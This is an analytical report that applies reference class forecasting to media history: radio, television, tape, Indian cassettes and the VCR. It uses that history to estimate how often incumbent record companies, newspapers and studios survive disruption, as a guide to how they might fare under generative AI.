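# What incumbent survival through past media disruptions predicts for AI

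## What it means for an established firm to survive a new medium

Since the 1920s, radio, tape recorders, internet file sharing, streaming services and social platforms have changed how people copy, find and pay for the songs, films, news articles and other works that media companies make money from. The latest such technology is generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request. An *incumbent* is a firm among the leaders of its industry when a new technology arrives. An *entrant* is a firm that enters the industry with the technology or because of it. Some incumbents came through the earlier changes well, while others were sold, shrank or closed.

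Suppose a pension fund is considering a stake in a large record company and wants to estimate the probability that the company will still be a leader in fifteen years, after whatever AI does to music. A bank that lends to a newspaper group and a family that controls a film studio face the same question. An analyst could study the company's contracts, managers and plans for AI. She could also set those details aside for a moment and ask how often incumbents kept their place in earlier media disruptions.

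### Forecasting from past cases

The second approach is called the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's second answer a fluke, not evidence for the method. He argues more generally that a well-chosen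 set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, while a detailed plan can miss by a very wide margin.

Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People are more prone to this with AI than with most subjects.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large building projects, turned the idea into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes its three steps. The forecaster first picks a *reference class*, the set of past cases that resemble the one at hand. She then records how those cases turned out. Last, she compares her own case with that record and adjusts her forecast. When the outcome is yes or no, the record can be summarized as a *base rate*, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

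The first practical use was for Edinburgh's tram Line 2. In 2004 its promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £319 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2013) reports that a class of 46 comparable rail projects implied a cost of £357 million, and even that figure carried a 50% risk of an overrun. A client who would accept only a 20% risk needed to budget £400 million. These estimates did not require finding the particular flaw in the promoters' plan.

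The hard part is choosing the reference class. Flyvbjerg wants it broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, and these requirements conflict. The similarity that matters may also be a less obvious one. Collins, in *The outside view*, reproduces Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a chemical company planning a plant with a new processing technology. Its managers might learn more from plants of any kind built around an untried process than from plants that make the same chemical, since the novelty of the process may matter more than the product. Similarly, a film studio facing AI belongs both with other film studios and with firms of any kind whose product a machine has learned to imitate, and the two classes may lead to different forecasts.

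The number of past cases matters too. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum. Media executives seem to use fewer. The head of a major film studio told interviewers for McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* that he typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

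Even thirty cases give only a rough estimate of how often incumbents survive. If 12 of 30 past incumbents kept their position, the base rate would be 40%. The usual 95% margin would be about 18 percentage points either way if the cases were independent. The true margin is wider because some firms faced the same disruption. Five record companies that met file sharing in the same year, for example, provide less information than five firms from five different episodes.

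The adjustment in the last step has a simple formula. Take the average of the class, then move from it towards the forecaster's own estimate by a fraction *r*, which measures how well such estimates have matched outcomes before:

adjusted forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

If *r* is 0, the forecaster's judgment is worthless and the class average stands. If *r* is 1, she can forget the class. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo give the case of a planner who expects a railway to cost $4 billion when similar railways cost $7 billion on average. With *r* at 0.6 the adjusted forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. (Lovallo and Kahneman's film example, as Collins reproduces it, has the two terms the wrong way round. It starts from the executive's hunch of $95 million, moves towards the class average of $40 million and arrives at $62 million. The right order gives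 $73 million.)

Roughly the same calculation works for the pension fund. Suppose the analyst has studied the record company and thinks it has an 80% chance of staying on top, against a base rate of 40% in the hypothetical class above. Forecasts of how companies will fare in fifteen years are not very good, so let *r* be 0.3. The adjusted estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (80 − 40), or 52%. Her research therefore raises the estimate by only 12 of the 40 points between the base rate and her own forecast.

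Reference class forecasting has known weaknesses. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that using the base rate unadjusted assumes the new case will go no better or worse than past ones. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and both limits matter for AI. The method also earned its reputation on roads and railways, where researchers can compare budgets with final costs for hundreds of finished projects. The evidence from business is thinner. McKinsey Quarterly describes a group at a private-equity company that expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The comparison was a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't show what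 the investment went on to earn.

### The medium, the industry and the firm

The usefulness of a base rate depends on what it counts, and popular accounts of media change often confuse three things: a medium, the revenue of the industry built on it, and the particular firms in that industry. The Swedish writer Ola Larsmo, in *The temptations of the dinosaur theory*, rejects the idea that new media kill old ones and argues that each type finds a niche. Scolari (2013), in *Media Evolution*, offers a model of how media emerge, dominate, survive and die out. Both works are about media rather than firms, so even if Larsmo is right, a pension fund that has invested in a record company would not learn from him whether that company will survive.

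American radio shows how much the three can differ. The medium itself is doing fairly well. According to the Pew Research Center, 92% of Americans aged 12 and over listened to broadcast radio in a given week in 2009, and 82% still did in 2022. On a different measure, which covers only adults, radio reached 87% a week in the first quarter of 2026, according to Radio Online's *Nielsen*.

Radio has fared worse in revenue. Dick Taylor, a commentator on the radio business, puts the industry's advertising revenue at $18.1 billion in 2006 and $13.3 billion in 2009, at the bottom of the recession. It has not recovered. For 2026, the research firm BIA expects about $12.2 billion from over-the-air and online radio combined, according to TALKERS's *BIA Advisory Ups U.S. Local Advertising Forecast* (2026). If the two series are comparable, which they may not quite be, the industry has lost a third of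 its revenue in twenty years, before adjusting for inflation. Macmillan's *The Economics of Broadcast Radio*, a textbook chapter, gives a higher peak of $21.7 billion in 2006, which would make the fall steeper. It also notes that the number of stations kept growing while revenue dropped.

Cumulus Media, one of the largest owners of American radio stations, filed on 4 March 2026 for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts. According to TALKERS's *Cumulus Exits Chapter 11 Reorganization* (2026), it came out on 16 October after its lenders cancelled about $600 million of debt in exchange for all of the shares and $50 million of new notes that they can convert into shares. The old shareholders were left with nothing. The company has a new board and the same management, and Weidner (2026), in *USA*, adds that its shares no longer trade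 on the stock market. Listeners to Cumulus stations may not have noticed any of this.

### Three outcomes and a fixed clock

Cumulus kept its name, stations and chief executive, but not its owners. If the only categories are "survived" and "failed", different authors will classify such a case differently. Using three outcomes avoids most of this problem. An *independent survivor* is still among the leaders, and under the same control, 15 years after the start date. An *absorbed* incumbent's business still ranks among the leaders after 15 years, but under a new owner or as part of a merged company. A *displaced* incumbent has closed, broken up or dropped out of the leading group within the 15 years. Cumulus counts as absorbed if it holds its rank.

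The survival rate can vary widely with the definition of survival. Of ten incumbents, for example, four might stay independent, three might be acquired and three might fail. The rate would be 40% if survival means independence and 70% if it means that the business continued. Both figures are valid, but shareholders and chief executives probably care about the first, while employees and musicians whose recordings the company owns may care more about the second.

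These definitions have awkward consequences. "Absorbed" covers both the family that sells a thriving studio at the top of the market and the owners who lose theirs to lenders, so the label doesn't show whether anybody did well. A company that breaks up counts as displaced even if every piece prospers inside a rival. And because leadership is relative, an incumbent can lose half its revenue and remain an independent survivor if its competitors shrink too. Judging whether the shares were a good investment requires the industry's revenue as well as the count of firms.

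The date on which survival is measured matters as much as the categories. Cumulus would have counted as independent on 3 March 2026 but not by 17 October. An author who chooses a separate closing date for each episode can produce nearly any survival rate by stopping before or after the bad year. A fixed horizon prevents this. The list of incumbents also needs to be set at the start date, because a list drawn up from memory leaves out forgotten firms, most of which failed.

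Fifteen years is a compromise. After five years, a new technology may have barely affected the leading firms, which can live for a while on old contracts and habits. After forty, takeovers and failures that would have happened anyway obscure the technology's effects, since large companies lose their position at a steady rate even in quiet times. Fifteen years is also about as far ahead as an investor is likely to ask about. For AI, the fifteen years are not yet over on any reckoning. Counted from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they end in late 2037.

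### Five links

Radio and file sharing affected record companies differently, so a count that treats them as interchangeable loses useful information. Splitting a media business into five links helps show which ones each technology threatened.

| Link | Record company | Newspaper group | Film studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the work | Signs artists and pays for recording | Employs reporters and editors | Develops, finances and shoots films |
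| Owning the rights | Holds the master recordings | Holds its articles and archive | Holds the films and their characters |
| Distributing copies | Presses discs, supplies files to online services | Prints and delivers the paper, runs a website | Supplies cinemas, broadcasters and online services |
| Reaching an audience | Radio play, playlists, promotion | Reading habits, search results, shared links | Advertising, stars, release dates |
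| Getting paid | Sales and licence fees | Subscriptions and advertising | Tickets, licence fees and subscriptions |

Radio disrupted payment, because people who could hear music free at home had less reason to buy the record. That conflict has never quite ended. American stations still get much of their music free from the record industry, and Macmillan puts programming at only about 20% of a typical station's budget. Tape disrupted the distribution of copies, since any household with a recorder could make its own. File sharing disrupted both distribution and payment by letting strangers exchange perfect copies for free. Streaming disrupted distribution again, with a legal, paid service that replaced the sale of copies and often belonged to an entrant. Social platforms disrupted the link to the audience, as readers began to find articles through feeds that the newspapers did not control,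 and advertisers followed them.

AI first affects the production of media, because a model can make a passable song, article or film clip for very little money. None of the five earlier technologies affected production first. Many past incumbents lost control of copying or of their audience, but far fewer faced a newcomer that could suddenly make their product. AI also affects rights and audiences. Developers have trained models on works that media companies own, which puts the value of the rights in dispute, and a chatbot that answers a question about the news can keep the reader from visiting the newspaper.

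## Radio and the record companies, 1922 to 1940

Radio offered free music when record companies were charging 75 cents or more for a disc that played about four minutes a side. KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular commercial broadcasts in November 1920, and by 1923 the United States had more than 500 stations. Americans owned about 1.5 million receivers in 1923 and 16.7 million in 1932. The record business was already large when radio arrived. In 1921 Americans spent nearly $600 million (in 1983 dollars) on records, slightly more per head than they would spend in 1950.

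These figures come from the economist Stan Liebowitz's *Statement before the Committee on the Judiciary Regarding HR 848*, his testimony to Congress on whether radio stations should pay for the recordings they play. Recording History's *Depression and Consolidation 1925-1940* dates the start of broadcasting a little later, to around 1922 in parts of the country. A 15-year period counted from 1922 ends in 1937, and counting from 1920 instead would change none of the outcomes below.

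### Why hits and falling sales can go together

Radio reduces record sales when people listen to free music instead of buying it (the substitution effect) and increases them when people hear a song and want to own it (the exposure effect). Liebowitz thinks the substitution effect is much stronger. His simplest evidence is that in 2001 Americans listened to the radio for about 2.7 hours a day and to recordings they had bought for about 40 minutes. Few people would spend nearly three hours a day choosing what to play for 40 minutes, so most radio listening must be for its own sake. Radio also takes time away from playing records, and people who play fewer records need fewer new ones.

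The strength of the effect depends on what the listener wants. Radio competes with a record collection when people want music on in the kitchen or the car, which it provides very well. It is a poor way to hear one particular song, since even a song in heavy rotation may play only twice a day.

Record companies have nevertheless always courted radio stations, and some have paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice known as payola. Broadcasters take this as proof that airplay sells records. Liebowitz replies that this argument commits the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what holds for each member of a group holds for the whole. He argues that airplay can help one record sell without increasing total sales, just as one spectator at a basketball game can get a better view by standing up, but the whole crowd can't.

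Suppose that without radio, ten records would sell 100 copies each, or 1,000 in all. With radio, stations play two of them, which sell 250 copies each, while the other eight sell 40 each, for a total of 820. Records on the air outsell the others by about six to one, so every company is willing to pay for airplay, even though total sales have fallen by 18%. The history of payola, the practice of paying for airplay, fits this account of companies competing for market share. Ronald Coase, an economist whom Liebowitz cites, found that small labels favored payola and that large ones had tried for decades to have it outlawed.

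To measure the total effect, Liebowitz compared 99 American cities in 1998 and 2003. He matched album sales with listening diaries collected by the ratings company Arbitron and with census figures on income, age, education and internet use. He then tested whether album sales had fallen further in the cities where people had cut back least on music radio. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between cities, such as a student population that buys a lot of music every year. He found that an extra hour of music radio a day went with about 0.75 fewer albums per person per year, when the average person bought about 2.7. By that estimate, an hour less radio a day, which would roughly halve listening, would raise album sales by almost 30%.

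The estimate is fragile. If every city counts equally, the effect is close to zero. It becomes large only when Liebowitz gives more weight to big cities or drops the places where his sources covered too little of the population, and even then it is only borderline statistically significant. The weighting is reasonable because the small-city data were poor. But no city in the sample was without radio or nearly without it, so the result is weak evidence of how many albums people would buy if radio did not exist.

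Dertouzos's *Radio Airplay and the Record Industry* (2008), a study for the National Association of Broadcasters, reached the opposite conclusion. He also used 99 markets, for 2004 to 2006, but measured radio by plays multiplied by listeners. He attributed between 14% and 23% of album and track sales to airplay. He accuses Liebowitz of mishandling the distribution of audiences. Liebowitz suspects an error in one of the data sets and offered to exchange data, but Dertouzos told him that the broadcasters would not release theirs. *The Proposed Performance Rights Act Would Result in Additional Costs* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the link between airplay and sales as unclear.

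Liebowitz also compared the United States with Britain, where the BBC had a legal monopoly of radio until the early 1970s and played little rock and roll. Commercial stations opened from 1973. If airplay enlarged the market, British record sales should have gained on American sales over the next 25 years. Instead, British album sales per head rose about 2% less than American sales, and the share of national income that the British spent on records fell by about 13% relative to the American share. Liebowitz reads this as a small negative effect of airplay on sales. But his British figures start in 1973, six years after the BBC had promised its own pop network, so they miss the first jump in airplay.

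### Victor's sales before the crash

The American record industry changed much more in the 1920s, but radio was not its only problem. Manufacturers had built too much capacity after the First World War, and from late 1929 their customers were running out of money. The Victor Talking Machine Company, the largest American maker of records and phonographs, helps separate these causes because its sales collapsed between 1923 and 1925, while the economy was growing and four years before the crash.

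Brooks's *Columbia Corporate History* reports that Victor's business fell by 20% from 1923 to 1924 and by another 20% the following year, a total of 36%. Time's *Phonograph Boom* reports a fall of nearly half by 1925, from more than $50 million a year when radio arrived. The decline came before the Depression, so the Depression did not cause it.

Overproduction contributed substantially to Victor's troubles in the mid-1920s. Edie (2020), in *Victor's Overproduction Problem and the Financial Crisis of 1924-1925*, an article for collectors, reports that the company was in difficulty before most homes had a radio. Its patents were expiring, and so many low-priced rivals had entered that by 1921 the industry could make far more phonographs than it could sell. Victor raised money from shareholders in 1922 and kept building. It sold to distributors, who stored the machines until shops ordered them.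 It also recorded a profit when a machine was made, whether or not anyone bought it, so managers failed to see how badly shop sales had stalled in the fall of 1923. By the spring of 1924 the distributors had full warehouses and refused to take more machines. Victor laid off thousands of workers before Christmas and cleared the stock in a half-price sale in the summer of 1925.

The company's own figures, given in Baumbach's *Look for the Dog* (1990), show sales of 403,580 machines in 1923, 411,009 in 1924 and 262,274 in 1925. The number of machines sold therefore rose slightly in 1924, the year in which Brooks says the business shrank by a fifth. Customers had moved to cheaper models, with sales of portables more than doubling while those of flat-topped consoles fell by a fifth. Baumbach's table also leaves out records, and it probably counts machines that distributors had bought but could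 not sell.

Radio probably doesn't explain the whole fall in Victor's sales. By 1925 there were about 4 million receivers in a country of some 26 million households. Even if every home with a receiver had stopped buying from Victor, those homes would have needed to account for more than a third of its sales to produce the whole decline. They might have, since well-off families bought both radios and records, and a family with $100 to spend on a music machine could now choose a radio.

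Victor's recovery while radio ownership was rising also suggests that radio alone did not cause the slump. In 1925 Victor adopted electrical recording, which used microphones and sounded much fuller, and released a new phonograph designed for it. The Talking Machine World's *Victor T. M. Co.'s 1927 Sales Total $46,886,842* (1928) gives a profit of $7.3 million for 1927, and sales had been almost as high in 1926. Meanwhile, the number of radios rose from 4 million to 6.5 million.

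Radio accounted for some of this recovery, however, since by 1929 more than 60% of the machines in Baumbach's table contained a receiver. Record sales across the industry did not recover in the same way. In Liebowitz's series they fell until 1925 and stayed well below their 1921 level until 1929, although the economy grew by 48% between 1921 and 1928. It is likely that radio took a lasting part of the market for records, and that overproduction and an outdated phonograph turned a loss of sales into a crisis at Victor.

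The sources disagree on when record sales fell. David Morton, a historian whom Liebowitz quotes, says the market for popular records collapsed once network radio started in the mid-1920s. In Liebowitz's own figures, sales fell earlier and were steady while the networks were starting up.

### The Depression

Then the market nearly disappeared. Brooks puts the industry's output at 105 million records in 1929, 31 million in 1931 and 10 million or less in 1933. National output fell by 26% over the Depression, and Liebowitz doubts that poverty alone could cut record sales by more than 90%. He estimates from British and American data for 1973 to 2000 that a 1% fall in income reduces album sales by about 2%. At that rate, sales would have fallen by roughly half from their 1929 level, to about 50 million records. The estimate is imprecise and comes from another era, but 50 million is far above the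 10 million or less that Brooks reports. Cinemas had regained their audiences by 1935, and radio kept growing throughout the Depression.

Record sales recovered while radio was still spreading. Time dates the upswing to 1934, when a new company called Decca began selling discs by stars such as Bing Crosby for 35 cents. Liebowitz finds no recovery before 1938. Recording History also places the rise in the late 1930s and attributes part of it to jukeboxes, which needed new discs every week or so. By about 1939 the industry was taking in roughly $36 million a year, up from $2.5 million in 1932. Two-thirds of American homes had a radio by 1935, so free music evidently did not eliminate demand for cheap records.

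### The four leaders of 1922

Four companies led the American business when broadcasting spread, and each met the slump in a different condition.

Victor was profitable when the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the largest maker of radio sets and the founder of the NBC network, bought it in 1929. Recording History presents Victor as too weak at the time of the sale to survive the Depression alone, but its 1927 accounts don't support that. Brooks believes, however, that only RCA's ownership kept Victor alive in the early 1930s, when practically all the independent labels vanished. By the end of the decade RCA Victor was again the largest record company, with Decca second. This report records Victor's 1937 outcome as absorbed.

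Columbia was in trouble before radio could have hurt it much. A slump in 1921 cut its sales from $47 million to $19 million, and it owed money for factory space and phonograph cabinets it had ordered during the boom. New labels were selling discs for 50 cents when Columbia had been charging a dollar. In October 1923 its creditors forced it into receivership, which put court-appointed managers in charge. It emerged in February 1924 and then faced competition from radio. A year later Louis Sterling, the head of its former British branch, paid $2.5 million for control, largely because the inventors of electrical recording would license the process only through an American company.

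Sterling made Columbia profitable again. In 1927, according to Brooks, Columbia took over a chain of stations that was still being planned, renamed it the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) and supplied ten hours of programs a week. The costs were too high, and within months Columbia sold the network, which kept the name.

Four years later a merger in Britain left Victor with an indirect stake in Columbia, its main American competitor, and antitrust law forced Sterling to hand his Columbia shares to a group of banks. In January 1932 the banks sold Columbia to Grigsby-Grunow, a maker of refrigerators and radio sets, which was itself in receivership by November 1933. The American Record Corporation, which bought up failed labels, acquired Columbia in early 1934 for $70,000. After 1936 the Columbia label carried only occasional classical and specialty records. CBS bought American Record in December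 1938 (Brooks gives 1939) and rebuilt Columbia into the country's leading label. Columbia counts as displaced here because its outcome is assessed in 1937, before that revival. Over a longer period it would count as absorbed.

Edison, whose founder had invented the phonograph in 1877, stopped making records. Recording History dates this to 1929, before the Depression took hold, while a BBC history that Liebowitz quotes blames the crash. Edison's discs had a different groove and did not play properly on ordinary machines, which left the company with fewer and fewer customers and little that a rival would want to buy. Edison counts as displaced in 1937.

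Brunswick was the newcomer, the record arm of a maker of billiard tables and sporting goods that had begun producing phonographs in 1916. The parent company sold its record business to the film studio Warner Bros. in April 1930, and within two years Warner passed the label to American Record. By 1937, Brunswick had been displaced.

The codes for Columbia and Brunswick depend on how one ranks American Record, which was probably the third-largest company in what was left of the industry. If it counts as a leader, Brunswick could be coded as absorbed, and perhaps Columbia too. But the stricter code seems fairer, because CBS paid only $700,000 for the whole group in 1938, less than a third of what Sterling had paid for control of Columbia alone. Decca was taking in about $4 million a year at the time.

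### The newspapers fight over news

Radio depended more on newspapers for news than on record companies for music. Stations could fill an evening with live bands, and record companies had no legal right to stop them from playing discs, since American copyright did not cover recordings until the 1970s. The companies could only forbid their stars to broadcast, and some tried. News was harder to replace, because the agencies that gathered it sold mainly to newspapers or, like the Associated Press, belonged to them.

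In 1933 the news agencies stopped supplying the networks, and CBS responded by setting up a newsroom. That December the two sides met at the Biltmore Hotel in New York and agreed that CBS would close its newsroom and the networks would broadcast two five-minute bulletins a day from agency material. The bulletins would have no sponsors and would air too late in the morning and evening to beat the papers to the news. Liebowitz notes that pressure from British publishers had already led to a similar restriction in the BBC's original license, which barred it from broadcasting news it had not bought from the agencies.

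The American agreement lasted barely a year in practice. Many independent stations had never signed it, and new agencies formed to serve them. In 1935 two of the established agencies also began selling news to sponsored programs.

Buying stations worked better for the publishers. Some papers, including the *Detroit News* and the *Chicago Tribune*, had been on the air since the early 1920s, and by 1940 newspapers owned or had ties to about a third of American stations. Daily newspaper circulation was around 40 million at both the start and the end of the 1930s. Radio had taken some national advertising and was reporting big stories first, but it could not carry a page of classified advertisements or a department store's price list, which paid for much of the paper.

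### The networks meet television

By the late 1940s radio companies were themselves the incumbents. Television reached 9% of American households in 1950 and 87% in 1960. It took radio's national advertisers, types of program, evening audience and stars such as Jack Benny, according to Jacapps' *Dispelling the “Radio Survived TV So We’ll Survive The Internet” Myth*, a radio consultant's essay that draws on the Macmillan textbook.

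The owners of the two largest radio networks, NBC and CBS, mostly gained in television what they lost in radio. They had held commercial television licenses since 1941 and used radio profits to cover television's early losses. They already had performers, sponsors and contracts with local stations across the country, many of which were opening television stations too. The regulator helped them by accident when it stopped issuing new television licenses between 1948 and 1952, which protected stations already on the air. DuMont, a manufacturer of television sets, started a television network without a radio network behind it and had to give up in 1956.

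The 15-year period runs from 1948, when television networks began to fill their evening schedules, to 1963. That year RCA still owned NBC, William Paley still ran CBS, and both networks led television, so each counts as an independent survivor. ABC, the smallest of the three radio networks that moved into television, counts as absorbed because it merged in 1953 with a chain of cinemas whose president took charge. Mutual, a cooperative of radio stations, counts as displaced. It never built a television network, changed hands several times in the 1950s, and went through bankruptcy in 1959.

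Radio itself survived through other people's efforts. Transistor sets and car radios let people listen away from the living room, and station owners such as Todd Storz in Omaha, who developed the Top 40 format, played them records all day.

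## Tape: cassettes, video recorders and the first cheap copies

Radio let people hear songs for free, and tape recorders let them keep copies. By 1980 an American household could copy an album, or a film shown on television, for the price of a blank tape. Each copy was worse than its source, so people seldom made copies of copies.

Tape also made it cheap to enter the business. Pressing records takes a factory and printing films takes a laboratory, but an illegal cassette business in India needed only two cassette players and a supply of tape, spools and cases, according to ICMR's *The T-Series Story* (2002), a management case study. Incumbents could therefore lose sales both to customers who made their own copies and to small producers who sold cheaper ones. Tape affected the three industries below differently. For each, the 15 years run from 1980 to 1995.

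### The record majors and home taping

Six companies led the Western record business in 1980: CBS, RCA, Warner, PolyGram, EMI and MCA. Their main worry was home taping, the copying of records, cassettes or broadcasts for private use. A July 1982 letter in the Reagan Library (1982) supported a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, and control over shops that rented out records for copying. In 1984, Congress gave the companies control over record rental but not the royalty.

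Record companies and electronics manufacturers each paid for studies of home taping, which invariably contradicted each other, according to the Congressional Record (1990). Congress therefore asked its own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to investigate. The agency's report, *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989), used a fall 1988 survey of 1,500 people. It found that four in ten Americans over age ten had taped music in the previous year, about twice the share of a decade earlier. Most of those who copied a recording had copied one they owned, often to play in the car. About a fifth had copied a borrowed recording or made a tape for a friend.

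The survey did not settle how many sales taping displaced. People who taped bought more music than people who didn't, but most of the people who didn't tape never listened to recorded music, so the comparison mainly separates music lovers from everyone else. About one person in seven had bought a recording in order to tape it, so taping also helped to make some sales. William Johnson, an economist who analyzed the answers for the agency, could not find a statistically significant estimate of how far copies replaced purchases. Michael Katz, another of its economists, concluded that the survey could support widely different estimates, depending on the assumptions.

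In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act. It put a small royalty on digital audio recorders and blank digital media, required the machines to block copies of copies, and barred lawsuits against consumers who taped music for private use. Digital tape never became popular, so the royalty brought in little. It did not apply to the ordinary cassette decks that people already owned.

By then the majors had been making money from tape for years. In 1988 Americans bought more prerecorded cassettes than any other music format. The compact disc, introduced in the early 1980s, helped even more, because many people bought new copies of albums they already owned on vinyl. The industry's growth therefore shows only that the gains from new formats were larger than any losses from home taping, which may still have reduced sales.

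All six companies were still among the leaders in 1995, but four had new owners and so count as absorbed. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and sold RCA's record business to the German publisher Bertelsmann. Sony bought CBS Records for $2 billion in a deal that closed in January 1988. Warner merged with the magazine publisher Time in 1990, and the Japanese electronics company Matsushita bought MCA around the end of that year.

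PolyGram and EMI count as independent survivors, though both cases are borderline. Philips, the Dutch company that invented the cassette, owned PolyGram jointly with Siemens in 1980 and later bought Siemens out, but sold PolyGram in 1998. EMI merged with Thorn Electrical just as the period began, so it would count as absorbed if the start date were earlier.

### The Indian cassette market

The Gramophone Company of India, an offshoot of EMI that sold records under the His Master's Voice (HMV) label, had most of India's record business. Manuel's *The regional North Indian popular music industry in 2014* describes how this company and a small circle of film composers and singers dominated North Indian popular music for about 40 years. Few people outside the cities could afford records or had the electricity to play them.

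Import restrictions kept cassette players scarce until the government relaxed them, in 1978 according to ICMR, or in the early 1980s according to Manuel. Workers returning from the Gulf brought home combined radio and cassette players, and Frontline reports that smugglers brought others in from Nepal. Manuel argues that the delay made the eventual change more abrupt. Several hundred new producers appeared during the 1980s, many selling regional and devotional music that the film industry had ignored.

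The Gramophone Company pursued cassettes but needed government licenses to expand production. The Supreme Court of India's *The Gramophone Co. of India Ltd. vs. The Collector of Customs, Calcutta* (1999) records that it held a license in 1977 to make 1.2 million a year. By April 1987 it had a capacity of 10 million and permission to reach 30 million. It ordered high-speed duplicating machines from New York in late 1989. Customs refused to apply the lower import duty for industrial expansion, and a tribunal agreed, reasoning that copying tapes was a service like developing photographs. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in November 1999, when cassettes were becoming obsolete.

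Rediff's *Piracy?... Ji, hamare business mein to yen sab chalta hain* (1997), a magazine profile of the founder of T-Series, blames the incumbent's stupidity in sticking to records. The court's account suggests the state was also to blame. Even so, the incumbent took more than two years to order the machines after it got permission to expand.

Pirates undersold legal cassettes, which cost about 36 to 45 rupees in the early 1980s. According to Frontline, pirates put the songs of three films on one tape and charged 20 to 25 rupees. They paid no royalties, and they avoided the excise duty on legal companies, which ICMR puts at 15%. The duty explains only part of the price gap, and only until March 1984. The government exempted recorded cassettes from it that month, according to the Parliament of India's *Loss of Revenue Due to Piracy of Music Cassettes* (1986).

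The largest new firm was T-Series, the label of Gulshan Kumar, whose family had run a fruit-juice business and then a record shop in Delhi. People in the music trade widely believed that he had started as a pirate, which he denied. By the mid-1980s he was selling legal cassettes at around 25 rupees, helped by government loans and subsidies reserved for small firms. He hired unknown singers to re-record film songs that the Gramophone Company (HMV) owned, which the rules on older songs allowed if the producer sent notice and a small royalty. The Caravan's *The Stuff Bollywood Films Are Made Of* reports that T-Series issued thousands of these covers, many of songs that HMV had not thought worth releasing.

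Pirates clearly lost share of the Indian market between the early 1980s and 2000, but there are no reliable figures for market shares. ICMR puts the pirates' share at as much as 90% in the early 1980s, 65% in the 1990s and 40% in 2000. These percentages are rough, since ICMR also reports that pirates made 175 million of the 580 million cassettes sold in 1997, or only 30%. T-Series claimed 65% of the cassette market in the mid-1990s, but its main company had a turnover of 1.5 billion rupees in an industry that Outlook (1996) valued at 7.5 billion, which suggests a share nearer 20%.

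HMV still led most categories of the legal market in 1996, according to Outlook. By about 2000, ICMR ranked T-Series first and the Gramophone Company second. The Gramophone Company then had revenue of 1.46 billion rupees in an industry worth 12.5 billion, a share of about 12% if the two figures are comparable.

EMI had given up control by then. The Indian group RPG took over in 1985 according to Business Standard, or 1986 according to RPG's own history. The company was close to liquidation at the time. It spent years under government-supervised bankruptcy protection and returned to profit in the 1990s, according to IMD's *Gramophone Company of India (A)*. Because it was still among the leaders in 1995, it counts as absorbed, the same outcome as CBS Records, although unlike CBS it had lost most of its market.

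Old songs did much to keep GCI in business. In 1996 it was selling two million cassettes a month from its catalogue and 1.5 million from new films. Mazumdar (2000), in *At GCI, the Music's Playing the Band*, reports that the company held the rights to nearly half of all the Indian music ever recorded, and that its catalogue was worth 8 to 10 billion rupees, at least five times its annual revenue. GCI was preparing for a New York stock listing at the time.

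In April 2005 EMI sold its last 720,000 shares in the company, which had by then renamed itself Saregama. They made up 7.71% of the company, and the price was about 100 rupees a share. At that price all of Saregama's shares were worth a little over 930 million rupees, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure for the catalogue alone. The company has nevertheless lasted. Leeds University Business School's *Opportunities and challenges of platformisation in the Indian music streaming economy* lists it with T-Series and Zee as one of India's three domestic majors.

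### The studios and the video recorder

Hollywood made the gloomiest forecasts about tape and had the best outcome. In April 1982 Jack Valenti, president of the studios' trade association, asked a House subcommittee for a levy on video recorders and blank tapes. He said the recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler, a serial killer, was to a woman alone at home.

Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* reprints Valenti's arithmetic. In three days, 250 households taped 93 films. Valenti assumed they kept 56, scaled that up to a year and to all 2.4 million households with recorders, and valued the films at $50 each, for a total of $3.2 billion. (His testimony gives 6.5 million films, but the total requires 65 million.) His estimate implies that each household would keep about 27 films a year, worth roughly $1,360. Few households would have spent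 that much on films if they couldn't tape them.

Universal and Disney sued Sony soon after its Betamax recorder went on sale in late 1975, arguing that selling the machine made Sony liable for its customers' copying. A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, and an appeals court ruled for the studios in October 1981. On January 17, 1984, the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use, a kind of copying that needs no permission. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not cover pay television or people who built up a library of films.

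The studios went into video before the verdict. *The Brave New Ancillary World*, a film historian's chapter on the 1980s, dates Warner's video division to 1979 and Paramount's to 1980. Disney and MCA, the owner of Universal, both had fully operating video businesses by 1981, while they were still suing Sony. Between January 1979 and March 1980 the majors released 477 films on tape, when only 50 had been available before. But they expected more from pay-per-view cable. The chairman of MGM/UA imagined charging 20 million homes $5 each for *Rocky III* and keeping half, or $50 million in one night, but pay-per-view never became that large.

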